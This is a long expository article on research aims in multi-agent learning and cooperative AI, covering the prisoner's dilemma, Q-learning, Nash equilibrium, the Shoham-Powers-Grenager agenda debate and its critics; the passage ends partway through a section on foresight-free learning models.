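# Descriptive, normative and prescriptive aims in multi-agent learning and cooperative AI

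## Three questions about agents that learn from one another

Multi-agent learning is the study of agents that adapt their behaviour while other agents in the same environment may be adapting too. The agents may be people in a laboratory, firms in a market or computer programs. For example, when two rival sellers both use pricing software, each program adjusts to the other. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) notes that by 2015 a third of the largest third-party sellers on Amazon already set prices by algorithm.

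Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, had its first learning procedure by 1951. Computer scientists took up multi-agent learning much later, after working on single programs that learn by trial and error. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, reviewed both literatures and complained that researchers were pursuing different goals, often without stating them, which made results hard to compare. A game with two players and two moves is enough to show the problem.

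### The terms

An agent is anything that chooses actions and receives payoffs. A payoff is a number measuring how good an outcome is for the agent; machine-learning researchers usually call it a reward. A strategy is a full plan for choosing actions, and it may include chance, as when a rock-paper-scissors player picks each throw with probability one third.

In a repeated game, the same agents face the same choice every round. In a stochastic game, which is more general, several agents act, each receives a reward, and the next situation depends on their joint actions. Two robots in a warehouse aisle are in a stochastic game because their moves now determine what they can do next. Theorists often add up payoffs over many rounds using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, multiplying a payoff t rounds away by γ^t. A low γ describes an impatient agent or, equivalently, a game likely to end soon.

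A learning rule is a procedure that turns an agent's past experience into its next choice. In fictitious play, the procedure from 1951, the agent counts its opponent's past moves, treats their frequencies as fixed probabilities and picks the best reply. Shoham and colleagues give the example of an opponent who has played rock twice, paper twice and scissors once. The agent then assumes probabilities of 40% for rock, 40% for paper and 20% for scissors, so its best reply is paper.

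Q-learning takes another route. It belongs to reinforcement learning, in which, as Yang and Wang (2020) put it in *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective*, actions that lead to satisfactory outcomes become more frequent. The program keeps a table with a score Q for each action a in each situation s. After receiving reward r and landing in a new situation s′, it moves the old score part of the way towards what it has just found:

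$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

The step size α sets how far each update moves an action's score. The program usually takes the action with the highest score but occasionally tries another. In its basic form, it has no model of the other agents and treats them as part of the environment. This is reasonable if they behave in a fixed way, but it can fail if they are learning too.

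A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no single agent can gain by changing its own. Write u for an agent's payoff, s* for the equilibrium strategies, and the subscript −i for everyone except agent i. The condition, for every agent i and every alternative strategy, is

$$u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(s_i, s_{-i}^*)$$

A game can have many equilibria, and even at an equilibrium, two agents may still be able to do better by changing their strategies together. In *Learning in Multiagent Systems*, Vidal (2003) cautions that concepts like equilibrium describe how clever, well-informed people would act and do not necessarily explain what learning programs do.

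Self-play means training or testing an agent against copies of itself, which makes it unclear whether there is one agent or several. Yang and Wang remark that AlphaGo, the Go program that beat top professionals, is arguably a multi-agent system if the copy it plays against counts as another agent.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. The row player's payoff comes first.

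| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating if the other player cooperates, and 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating if the other defects. Defection is better in both cases, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round. But both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 each instead of 1. Mutual cooperation is also better than taking turns exploiting each other, since 5 and 0 average only 2.5.

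Repeating the game can make cooperation an equilibrium, because players can base their moves on what happened earlier. A player using the grim trigger strategy cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever. Against this strategy, steady cooperation is worth 3/(1−γ). Defecting at once is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + γ/(1−γ). Cooperation is at least as good when γ is ½ or more, so two sufficiently patient grim-trigger players are in equilibrium. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, however patient they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes a "folk theorem" according to which equilibria exist with any proportion of mutual cooperation, from none to all.

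The argument for cooperation holds only if the game is open-ended. If both players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, and therefore none in the round before, and so on back to the first.

### One run, looked at three ways

Two copies of a simple learning program, with no memory of earlier rounds, play this game repeatedly. At first both move at random. Against a random partner, cooperating earns 1.5 on average and defecting earns 3, so both programs begin to defect more often. As they do, the return on defecting falls from 3 towards 1, eventually dropping below their last estimate for cooperating, which was about 1.5. One program then tries cooperating again, gets 0 because the other defects, and returns to defecting. Both end up earning 1 per round.

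**Is this how real agents behave?** Answering this requires observation. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, wanted to know whether people would learn to reach what is now called a Nash equilibrium. They persuaded two colleagues to play a game of this form a hundred times. The players did not defect throughout, so the imagined run does not accurately describe how those two people behaved.

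It is more accurate as a description of programs, though how much more depends on the program. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found that randomly initialised learners, each improving its own return and treating the other as fixed, learn to defect with high probability in the endlessly repeated game. Bertrand and colleagues studied Q-learners in self-play that remember the previous round, and proved that they can learn to cooperate if their initial scores for each move are suitable. Their programs begin by always defecting. If the score for cooperating after mutual defection starts high enough, the score for defecting eventually falls below it, because mutual defection returns little, and both copies switch to cooperating. For a while they alternate, cooperating after mutual defection and defecting after mutual cooperation. Then the score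 for defecting after mutual cooperation drops too, and they settle on a strategy known as Pavlov or win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates whenever both players made the same move last time.

That result does not carry over directly to the payoffs in the table. For Pavlov to be stable against itself, γ must exceed the extra gained by defecting on a cooperator divided by the gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Here that ratio is 2 divided by 2, so no discount factor below 1 is high enough. The proof does show that learning programs do not always end up in mutual defection, and that anyone describing them has to report the payoffs, the memory and the starting values.

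**Is it a good or a stable outcome?** Answering this requires a standard and a calculation, so watching the programs is not enough. The outcome is stable because once both programs always defect, neither can gain by doing anything else. It is bad by the players' own payoffs, since both could have had 3, but it can still be good for others. If the players are two shops and "cooperating" means keeping prices high, their customers are better off when the shops defect.

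**How should a program have been built to do better?** A designer who controls both programs can simply have them cooperate, but a designer who controls only one has to specify what partner it will meet. Defecting is the best reply to a partner that always defects, so by the end of the run each program is already making its best reply. There is nothing left to improve as measured by regret, a common measure that compares an agent's reward with that of its best fixed action given what the others did. Any improvement has to come earlier, while the partner's behavior is still changing.

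Foerster and colleagues built a learner along those lines. When it adjusts its strategy, it accounts for how its own behaviour will change the other program's next learning step. Two of these learners came to cooperate by playing tit-for-tat, in which each copies the other's last move. The evidence comes from a trial against named opponents, and the basic method needs access to the other program's internal parameters, which a competitor would be unlikely to share. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that estimates the other program's strategy from its behaviour, and cooperation still emerged in a small grid-world game.

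Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Flood and Dresher thought their players' behaviour was a problem for the idea that equilibria are the natural solutions of games. In comments on a draft, John Nash replied that people's failure to defect throughout a long repeated game does not show that defecting would be irrational in a single round. He also doubted that anyone could reason backwards through a hundred moves.

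Programs can also deviate from the predicted equilibrium. Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, ran Q-learners with payoffs of 6, 4, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.2, half the level at which grim trigger becomes an equilibrium for those payoffs. Theory predicted constant defection, but the program they report on learned grim trigger because some situations had come up too rarely for its scores to reach their correct values. An analyst who knew only the equilibrium or only the program's strategy would have been wrong about the other.

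### Where the division comes from

Psychologists and decision theorists first drew these distinctions for individuals choosing under uncertainty. Baron (2012), in *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*, dates the clear three-way version to the 1980s, when three sets of writers reached it independently. Among them were Bell, Raiffa and Tversky (1988), in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*. For them, descriptive work concerns how people actually think and choose, and its test is whether it fits observed choices. Normative work concerns how an idealised, fully rational person would choose, and its test is whether the ideal is acceptable in theory. Prescriptive work concerns what would help real people, with their limited attention and anxieties, and its test is whether they decide better.

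One of their examples is a choice between two treatments for lung cancer. Among subjects shown survival rates, 37% preferred the second treatment, compared with 61% of those shown the same data as death rates. A descriptive theory has to account for that gap. Most normative theories don't allow for it, because the information is identical. A prescriptive adviser has to decide how to present the data to the patient. Even showing both versions at once is not neutral, because subjects who saw both chose much as the mortality group had.

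Baron compares normative work to philosophy, descriptive work to empirical psychology and prescriptive work to engineering, and gives practical reasons for keeping them apart. If researchers assume that people are rational and base their standard of good choice on what people do, they will conclude that people choose well and need no help. If they ask a real person to follow the ideal standard as a procedure, the time spent calculating may outweigh the benefit of a better decision.

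Economists had long conflated two of the three questions, the normative and the descriptive. Bell and colleagues observe that economic models of perfectly rational agents mostly serve as rough descriptions of real ones. The usual defence is that a few people would exploit any large departure from equilibrium, and that learning would then bring everyone back. That is an empirical claim about learning, and Flood and Dresher's hundred rounds suggest that it sometimes fails.

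"Normative" and "prescriptive" change meaning when they are applied to multi-agent learning. An idealised individual facing only chance has, at least in principle, a best choice. When other agents are also adapting, the best choice depends on theirs, so theorists replace rational choice with equilibrium as the normative standard. Prescriptive work changes because a decision analyst has to help the client as they are, while a programmer can design the agent that makes the decisions. The difference between the ideal chooser and the real one then comes mainly from limits on computing power and information.

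### Two meanings of "normative"

The meaning of "normative" was never fixed. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that some authors use "normative" and "prescriptive" interchangeably, and they say in a footnote that their own distinction applies only to that chapter. Shoham and colleagues chose "normative", "for lack of a better term", for the study of which learning rules are in equilibrium with each other, regardless of whether the result is good for anybody. In a repeated game a learning rule is a strategy, so one can ask whether a player using fictitious play and a player using Q-learning would each do worse by switching to some other rule.

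Researchers on cooperation between AI systems often use "normative" in a different sense. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses "normative disagreement" for differences over which mutually beneficial outcome to select. It expresses those differences as a choice between welfare functions, which rank outcomes by combining the payoffs of everyone affected.

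The first meaning can be called "normative in the equilibrium sense" and the second "normative in the welfare sense". The longer labels are useful because programs can pass one test and fail the other, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. Two programs that always defect pass the equilibrium test but fail the welfare test on any rule that prefers 3 each to 1 each. Two programs that cooperate unconditionally pass the welfare test, since they earn the highest total in the table, but fail the equilibrium test because either one could gain 2 a round by defecting.

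## The five research aims separated in 2007, and the objections to the list

Shoham, Powers and Grenager worked on their complaint for about five years. They say in a footnote that they presented a first version at a workshop in 2002 and a later one at a symposium in 2004. In May 2003, they also wrote a blunter survey of the same field. The final article appeared in 2007 in a special issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, where economists, computer scientists and engineers replied to it.

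### The work that had stalled

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2003) surveys a series of attempts to extend Q-learning from programs acting alone to programs facing other agents. A Q-learning program acting alone takes the value V of the next situation to be the highest score available there. When other agents are present, the scores have to cover joint actions, which combine the program's action with everyone else's. The program controls only its own part of a joint action and may not be able to obtain the highest score, so researchers needed another rule for V.

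Littman proposed one in 1994 for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In his method, minimax-Q, the program assumes the worst about its opponent:

$$V_1(s) \leftarrow \max_{P_1}\,\min_{a_2}\,\sum_{a_1} P_1(a_1)\,Q_1(s,(a_1,a_2))$$

Here P₁ is a mix of the program's own moves, with a probability for each. For every mix, the program finds the reply that would give it the lowest expected score, then chooses the mix for which that score is highest. In rock-paper-scissors this mix is one third each, with an expected score of 0 whatever the opponent does. Planning for the worst case suits zero-sum games because a self-interested opponent is trying to lower the program's score, and a less capable opponent cannot push the expected score below the worst case. Littman and Szepesvári later proved that the scores converge to the correct values, provided the program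 keeps trying every action.

Team games, in which all agents receive the same payoff, are manageable because every agent wants the joint action with the highest payoff. The remaining problem is to agree on one when several are equally good.

Most interactions lie between these extremes. For them, Hu and Wellman proposed Nash-Q in 1998. The program treats the current scores of all the agents as a game, finds a Nash equilibrium of that game and uses its own payoff there as the value:

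$$V_i(s) \leftarrow \mathrm{Nash}_i\big(Q_1(s,\cdot),\dots,Q_n(s,\cdot)\big)$$

Nash-Q needs one number for each player's payoff, but a game can have several equilibria with different payoffs. Gordon (2006), in *Agendas for Multi-Agent Learning*, uses the example of two people who go out every weekend, to the opera or to a football match. If both choose opera, the first gets 3 and the second gets 4. If both choose football, the first gets 4 and the second gets 3. If they go to different places, both get 0. A single weekend has three equilibria, and the first person's payoff is 3, 4 or, if both choose at random in the right proportions, about 1.7. Two programs that select different equilibria may also go to different places and both get 0.

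Hu and Wellman could prove convergence only if, at every step of learning, the scores formed a game with either a joint action that was best for everyone or a saddle point, an equilibrium at which a player cannot be worse off if the opponent changes its move. Shoham and colleagues thought it extremely unlikely that a game would meet this condition throughout, and found few natural examples other than zero-sum games and team games. The method was meant for general games, but its guarantees therefore applied mainly to games that others had already handled. If several equally good equilibria existed, the players also needed an outside "oracle" to tell them which one to play. Shoham and colleagues pointed out that it is then unclear why the players would use learning to coordinate at all.

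They had a deeper objection to how researchers judged these methods. The usual test was whether a program converged to an equilibrium in self-play, which does not show how it performs against a different program. The test also does not measure the agents' payoffs, only whether their moves settle into an equilibrium, so two programs that settle on mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma pass. And the equilibrium is usually that of a single round, although the agents are playing a repeated game that may have other, better equilibria.

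A convergence proof is still useful to a mathematician who wants to calculate an equilibrium. An economist who wants to model shoppers also needs evidence that shoppers learn this way, and a programmer entering a trading competition needs to know how much money the program will make. In 2003 the three wrote, "If (e.g.,) Nash-Q is the answer, what is the question?" They asked the same question about the whole field in the title of their 2007 article.

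### Five aims, each with its own test

The article lists five aims that Shoham and colleagues could make sense of, and they allowed that there might be more.

Researchers with a computational aim use learning as a method of calculation, and the game needs no real players. Fictitious play began as such a method. When it runs against itself in a zero-sum game, the frequencies of the moves approach an equilibrium. The method succeeds if it finds the right answer with an acceptable amount of computation. Shoham and colleagues described such procedures as "quick-and-dirty", usually less efficient than the best alternatives but easy to understand and program.

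The descriptive aim is to find formal models that match how people, animals or organisations learn in one another's presence. The usual test is a laboratory experiment, and the article cites work by Erev and Roth and by Camerer and colleagues. Shoham and colleagues complained that theorists sometimes rushed to prove that a learning rule leads to equilibrium before giving good reasons to think that anyone learns by it. Erev and Roth replied in *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models* (2007) that surprisingly simple models, with no foresight, can predict human learning in some multi-agent systems.

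Normative work, in the equilibrium sense, examines whether learning rules are in equilibrium with each other. The article's example is fictitious play and Q-learning, both "appropriately initialized", in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the answer depends on how the Q-learner is set up. A fictitious player always defects in this game, so its partner can earn at most 1 a round, and a Q-learner that occasionally tries cooperating gets 0 when it does. The Q-learner would gain by switching to plain defection, so the two rules are not in equilibrium. But if the Q-learner starts with a low enough score for cooperating and never experiments, both players defect throughout and neither can gain by changing its rule, so the rules are in equilibrium. Shoham and colleagues knew of only one published example of this kind of work, by Brafman and Tennenholtz.

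The other two aims are prescriptive. In cooperative prescriptive work, a designer controls all the agents but wants to run the system without a central controller, so each agent has to adapt to the others' choices. The designer judges the system by the value the agents achieve together and by the computation, communication and learning time they need. Equilibrium rarely matters here, because the agents cannot deviate from their programs. One example is Claus and Boutilier's work on learners in team games.

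In non-cooperative prescriptive work, the designer controls a single agent and wants it to earn a high reward. The designer has to specify which opponents the agent is tested against and explain why they are worth considering. Shoham and Powers had proposed a test with three parts. An agent must do almost as well as possible against every opponent in a chosen target class. Against any other opponent, it must earn almost as much as it could guarantee itself by playing safe. It must also perform well against copies of itself. Their algorithm provably met these requirements in two-player repeated games when the target class was opponents that never change their strategy.

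### How the list changed

The list in the 2003 survey had four aims, three of them prescriptive. The 2004 version had five, as Powers, Shoham and Vu (2007) confirm. Class slides by Kamar and Hendrix (2006), *On the Agenda(s) of Research on Multi-Agent Learning*, summarise the 2004 version and show that the computational aim was added. In the slides, equilibrium is still one of the answers to how agents should learn.

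| 2003 survey | 2004 paper | 2007 article |
|---|---|---|
| (absent) | Computational | Computational |
| Descriptive | Descriptive | Descriptive |
| Prescriptive: equilibrium | Prescriptive: equilibrium | Normative |
| Prescriptive: distributed AI | Prescriptive: distributed control | Prescriptive, cooperative |
| Prescriptive: "AI agenda" | Prescriptive: "AI agenda" | Prescriptive, non-cooperative |

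Moving equilibrium out of the prescriptive group was a substantive change. In 2003 Shoham and colleagues reasoned that how best to learn is a special case of how best to act, a question that traditional game theorists answer with an equilibrium. But equilibrium is a property of a whole set of learning rules, and someone designing one agent cannot choose the rules of the others. Shoham and colleagues had themselves written in their survey that a Nash equilibrium strategy "has no prescriptive force", which fits the 2007 arrangement better than the 2003 one.

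In 2003 they called the design of a single agent for a given class of opponents "the AI agenda" and the most suitable aim for their field. They placed minimax-Q under that aim and the work on team games under distributed AI, and they wrote that Nash-Q and its descendants fitted none of the four aims. The 2007 article also changes the tone, presenting the aims side by side and leaving readers to decide how important each one is.

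### A game in which a bad move teaches

Two small examples illustrate the article's doubts about methods carried over from single-agent settings and about equilibrium as a guide to play. The first is what economists call a Stackelberg game, which has a leader and a follower. The row player's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

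Down is better for the row player whatever the column player does, since it earns 2 rather than 1 against Left and 4 rather than 3 against Right. Game theorists call Up a dominated action. But if the row player keeps playing Down, an attentive column player will answer with Left, and the row player earns 2 a round. If the row player keeps playing Up, the column player does better with Right, so the row player earns 3 and the column player earns 2 instead of 1. Shoham and colleagues concluded that learning cannot be separated from teaching when other agents are adapting.

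Teaching has a price. Until the column player switches to Right, the row player gets 1 a round when Down would have brought 2. If the switch takes k rounds and γ is the discount factor, teaching is worthwhile when

$$\frac{1 + 2\gamma^k}{1-\gamma} \ge \frac{2}{1-\gamma}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \gamma^k \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Suppose the column player uses fictitious play and has seen Down ten times. Right becomes the better reply once Up accounts for more than a third of the row player's past moves, which takes six rounds of Up. In this case, the row player needs a discount factor of at least 0.89.

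Measuring success by regret would rule this out. A row player who settles on Up against Right earns 3 a round but has a regret of 1, because Down would have earned 4 against the same moves. Always choosing Down leaves the row player with no regret but earns only 2. Shoham and colleagues made the same criticism using the prisoner's dilemma, where a no-regret learner ends up always defecting and gives up any chance of sustained cooperation.

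Teaching does not always benefit the player being taught. Against the same fictitious player, the row player could play Up just over a third of the time, which would keep the column player playing Right. The row player would then average almost 3.7, and the column player about 0.7, less than the 1 it got before any teaching. The 2003 survey gives a simpler example, the game of chicken. Each player gets 2 if both yield and 0 if both dare. If only one dares, that player gets 3 and the other gets 1. A player who always dares will train a learning opponent to yield.

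Peter Stone, a computer scientist who had studied such "bully" strategies with Littman, pointed out in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question* (2007) that teaching works only if another agent is learning. He added that several teachers together can do badly; for example, two bullies playing chicken both get 0.

Teaching also requires the same players to meet again. Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, described large populations in which strangers meet at random and see only their own matches. A player who teaches an opponent there is unlikely to meet that opponent again for a long time, or anyone the opponent has since met. Playing only for the current round is therefore close to optimal, unless players are extremely patient. The row player should play Down in such a population. The Stackelberg example is sound for two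 firms that face each other every day, but it doesn't apply to everyone who learns among other learners.

### Who should have won at rock-paper-scissors?

The article's other example is a rock-paper-scissors tournament held in Toronto on 25 October 2005, with 495 entrants. The game's only Nash equilibrium is to throw each shape with probability one third, but Shoham and colleagues wrote that an entrant who did so would not win, and that the winners are never equilibrium players. That year's champion, a Toronto lawyer, claimed to have "read the minds" of the other competitors. Shoham and colleagues told the story partly as a joke, but also as a warning against relying on equilibrium to predict or recommend play in complicated games. They did expect two players to drift towards the equilibrium if they played each other for long enough, especially if both were computer programs, which can randomize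 more easily.

Fudenberg and Levine replied that the relevant question is whether the population as a whole resembles an equilibrium, meaning that no strategy would do better than average against the mix of people who turn up. They objected to focusing on the winner because someone would win even if every entrant threw at random. In a straight knockout with 495 entrants, a player with an even chance in each match wins the tournament about once in 500 attempts, and there is no reason for that player's throws to look special beforehand.

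For example, suppose one third of the entrants always throw rock, one third always throw paper and one third always throw scissors. Nobody is randomising, yet in a one-throw match against a random entrant, every choice breaks even on average. If 40% always throw rock and 30% throw each of the others, paper wins 40% of the time and loses 30%, so the population is not in equilibrium. The Toronto matches lasted several throws, which makes the test harder to pass, because an opponent would soon notice someone who always threw rock.

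Fudenberg and Levine are right that a champion's style is almost no evidence about whether equilibrium predicts how entrants in general play. The advice to entrants may still be good. Random play only breaks even on average, even against predictable opponents, so an entrant who can spot habits should exploit them. We would need a record of the throws in Toronto to know whether the entrants there had such habits. The economists wanted to predict how a population plays, while the computer scientists wanted to advise a competitor, and the list of aims is meant to expose this kind of difference.

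### Objections about what the list leaves out

Stone's main complaint was that the article frames a broad area of AI research in the language of game theory. In principle one can write any encounter between agents as a game, but doing so may not help solve the problem. In simulated robot soccer, Stone's example, each player has 10 teammates and 11 opponents, acts on incomplete information, and has to decide ten times a second where to run or kick. With the methods of the time, there was little hope of finding an equilibrium. Stone's own soccer agents learned how and where to pass against specific opponents without an explicit model of what those opponents were likely to do. The harder problem was deciding which parts of the game to learn.

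Stone also questioned one of game theory's best-known successes, the US communications regulator's auctions of radio spectrum. Academics had advised on the design, but they had to simplify the problem to analyse it, and bidders repeatedly found ways to exploit the resulting rules.

None of this requires a sixth aim. The designer of a soccer team controls the teammates but not the opponents, so the work combines the two prescriptive aims, and winning matches is a reasonable test of it. Stone's example is a stronger objection to the idea that a good test has to be a theorem. Shoham and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection, noting that many algorithms satisfy formal criteria but fail in practice, or the reverse. They also ran their own programs against rivals on games from GAMUT, a public collection.

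Stone left open whether learning could work at all in settings as complex as soccer. Learning has since worked in settings at least as demanding. Yang and Wang report that in 2019 AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game StarCraft II, ranked above 99.8% of human players, and that OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five.

Engineers contributing to the special issue had a related concern that engineering applications often come with different assumptions and practical problems from economists' models of games. These differences are a reason to choose different models and test conditions, but the purpose is still to make a system work, which the prescriptive aims already cover.

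Gordon added two tasks to the list, arguing that they come before the five aims, which all start from a game that somebody has already specified. One is modelling, which means deciding how much of the world to put into the game. A team of robots playing Capture the Flag could reason about laser readings and the force applied to each motor, or choose among behaviours such as "patrol" and "chase". The detailed model is more accurate, but computers of the time could hardly use it, so a team with the cruder model would probably play better.

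Design means changing the game. The builder might give the robots radios, teach them signals or tell them in advance how to break ties. In a commercial setting, the builder might allow binding contracts. Gordon's longer example is a factory whose suppliers deliver parts with fleets of robotic trucks. In some formulations of the problem, one equilibrium leaves the factory and every truck idle. A designer can prevent that by deciding what information the factory shares and how the suppliers negotiate.

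Gordon admitted that both tasks lack a good test. The usual one is to give the model to some learning programs and see how much they earn. If they do badly, the cause may be either the model or the learning. Gordon's remedy was to look for stronger guarantees about learning programs, in particular that they reach a Pareto-dominant equilibrium. By this Gordon meant an equilibrium where no other equilibrium would make one player better off without making another worse off.

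In the opera and football game, existing guarantees ensured each person an average payoff of little more than about 1.7 a weekend, which corresponds to ending up at the same event slightly less than half the time. If the two always go together and take turns choosing, each averages 3.5. Gordon thought it unreasonable to count the lower payoff as successful learning, even though it satisfies several standard criteria.

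This goal concerns whether an outcome is good for the parties jointly. The 2007 list covers that only for teams, whose members share a payoff anyway. Gordon's standard is still weak, since it accepts outcomes in which one person does much better than the other. It is also hard to guarantee. The algorithms that reached such equilibria did so only with very similar programs, in effect by all making the same take-it-or-leave-it offer.

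### Objections to separating the aims

Other critics accepted the five aims but doubted that they could be kept apart. In *What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning*, Tuyls and Parsons (2007) compared the field to a stew, an image they borrowed from a book about languages. The ingredients of a stew can still be told apart, but each takes on the flavour of the others. Tuyls and Parsons thought the most interesting work often mixed aims, and they objected to any scheme that puts each piece of research in its own category.

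Their evidence came from evolutionary game theory, which follows how strategies spread through a population. Its basic tool is the replicator equation. If p is the share of the population using a strategy, u is that strategy's payoff and ū is the average payoff, then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p\,(u - \bar{u})$$

Strategies that earn more than the average become more common. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, let x be the share of defectors. Defectors earn 5(1−x) + x and cooperators earn 3(1−x), so x grows at the rate x(1−x)(2−x). This rate is positive for every mixed population, so every mixed population moves towards universal defection. The calculation finds an equilibrium, but one can also read it as a description of how a population behaves, so Tuyls and Parsons counted such work as both computational and descriptive.

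One of their applications compared two kinds of auction with many buyers and sellers. In a clearing house, trades happen at fixed times, while in a continuous auction they can happen whenever somebody makes an offer. Parsons and two colleagues had modelled ten traders choosing among a few bidding rules, including one that imitates human behaviour and one written for software. If half the traders start with each of these two rules, they all end up using the software rule in the clearing house and the human-like rule in the continuous auction.

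Tuyls and Parsons noted that these results depend on the assumption that traders switch among a few established rules. The calculation can correctly show where the model leads while real traders do something else, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the error. This is why one piece of work can serve two aims and still need a separate test for each.

Their case for merging the two prescriptive aims is better. A typical software agent has its own goals, cooperates with some agents and competes with others, and changes partners as its goals and resources change. They give the example of parents who each want only to get their own children to school quickly. The parents may still share the driving because it saves them all time, and from a distance the result looks like a well-coordinated transport system. An engineer building agents for such a setting can't decide beforehand whether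 the problem is cooperative. The 2007 division depends on who controls the agents, and is clear only when one designer controls all of them or just one.

Tuyls and Parsons also placed the centre of the field where the computational, descriptive and non-cooperative prescriptive aims overlap, and thought the normative aim had less to offer. But by "normative" they largely meant classical game theory, which assumes perfectly rational players. Learning rules can be in equilibrium even when the players' reasoning is limited, so an argument against perfect rationality does not rule out the normative aim on the 2007 list.

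Tuyls and Parsons still agreed that researchers should state which aims they are pursuing. They thought this even more necessary when aims mix, because readers can then more easily mistake one kind of contribution for another.

Fudenberg and Levine ranked the aims from an economist's point of view. They put description first, together with prediction, by which they meant more than fitting data from laboratory experiments. They wanted to know when play will resemble an equilibrium, which equilibrium it will be, and what to expect if learning never settles down. Calculation was less important to them, and they noted that equilibrium among learning rules had attracted little interest in economics. They thought cooperative design might be useful to economists who devise institutions such as auctions.

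They also argued that the aims support one another, because people have had a long time to develop ways of learning in games, so a rule that works well is more likely to be one that people use. Fudenberg and Levine had followed this reasoning themselves. They considered universal consistency, a demanding property that requires a learner to earn at least as much as the best reply to the overall frequencies of its opponent's moves, whoever the opponent is. Ordinary fictitious play lacks this property, but a smoothed version that sometimes picks a move other than the best reply can have it. This suggested to them that the smoothed rule would also describe and predict behaviour better.

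This is a sensible way to find hypotheses, but only if researchers test separately whether a rule serves people well and whether people use it. People may not use the rules that would serve them well, and a researcher who treated a rule's success in a game as evidence of human behaviour would never discover this. Fudenberg and Levine's argument is thus compatible with the list. They also shared the main complaint behind it, agreeing that there had been a rush to equilibrium and that it is pointless to analyse whether arbitrary learning rules converge.

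### What later researchers did with the list

Some later writers have kept all five aims. More than a decade after the article, Yang and Wang wrote in their survey of the field that the aims were still useful for evaluating and categorising recent work. But two of their summaries differ from the original. They describe the computational aim as developing "efficient methods", although Shoham and colleagues had conceded that learning is usually not the most efficient way to calculate an equilibrium. They also ask whether fictitious play and Q-learning can *reach* an equilibrium with each other, whereas Shoham and colleagues asked whether the two *are* in equilibrium. Yang and Wang's version is close to the convergence question that Shoham and colleagues had found poorly motivated.

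A 2023 textbook by Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer lists only three aims, according to Dizaji's *A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Study of Evolution of Communication and Teaching* (2024): computing solutions to games, improving how agents behave and perform while learning, and simulating the behaviour of real populations. This list combines the two prescriptive aims, as Tuyls and Parsons wanted, and drops the normative aim.

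Dizaji's own study shows how loosely researchers can apply even the shorter list. Dizaji asks which system of government best helps communication and teaching to develop, and labels the question descriptive. The study simulates agents that gather materials, build houses and pay taxes to a planner, a program trained to meet a social objective. The most collectivist system did best in the simulations. To count as descriptive in the 2007 sense, the model would also have to match how people behave under different governments.

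Researchers still study the question behind the normative aim outside the textbook. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) compares two learning rules. Under the selfish rule, a learner adopts a new strategy only if it raises the learner's own payoff. Under the fairness-minded rule, the learner tries to raise the two players' total payoff when their payoffs are similar, and to reduce the gap when they are not. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 2, only about 6% of simulations with two selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation. When one of the two used the fairness-minded rule, most pairs ended up cooperating. Viewed as a proposal for how an agent might do well against a selfish partner, the fairness-minded rule belongs under the non-cooperative prescriptive aim.

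McAvoy and colleagues then let the learning rules themselves compete, with players switching to whichever had earned more. This test is an evolutionary analogue of asking whether learning rules are in equilibrium. Selfish learning won when players changed rules about as often as strategies, but when they changed rules more slowly, other learners repeatedly invaded populations of selfish ones. The team also examined data from an experiment in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They found that selfish learning could not explain people's behaviour when maximising their own payoff conflicted with fairness. This is evidence against selfish learning as a description of people, but it does not establish that they use the fairness-minded rule, however well that rule did in the simulations.

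## Describing how people, animals and programs learn together

A descriptive claim is about a particular population, such as students in a laboratory, mice in a cage or pricing programs on a shopping site. Researchers test it by comparing a model's predictions with data on how that population behaves, preferably data they did not use to build the model.

### A learner without foresight

In the 2007 exchange, Erev and Roth defended models they called "foresight-free". A learner of this type reacts only to past payoffs. It ignores the possibility that its current choice will change what others do later, or that trying an unfamiliar option will teach it something.

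Their main example is a variant of fictitious play for a choice between two options. The learner keeps a score q for each option. After every round, it moves each score part of the way towards the payoff x which that option gave, or would have given:

$$q_j \leftarrow (1-w)\,q_j + w\,x_j$$

It also keeps a running average, S, of how far its payoff fell short of the best one available in each round:

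$$S \leftarrow (1-w)\,S + w\,(x_{\text{best}} - x_{\text{obtained}})$$

The probability of choosing option k in the next round is then

$$P_k = \frac{e^{\lambda q_k/S}}{e^{\lambda q_1/S} + e^{\lambda q_2/S}}$$

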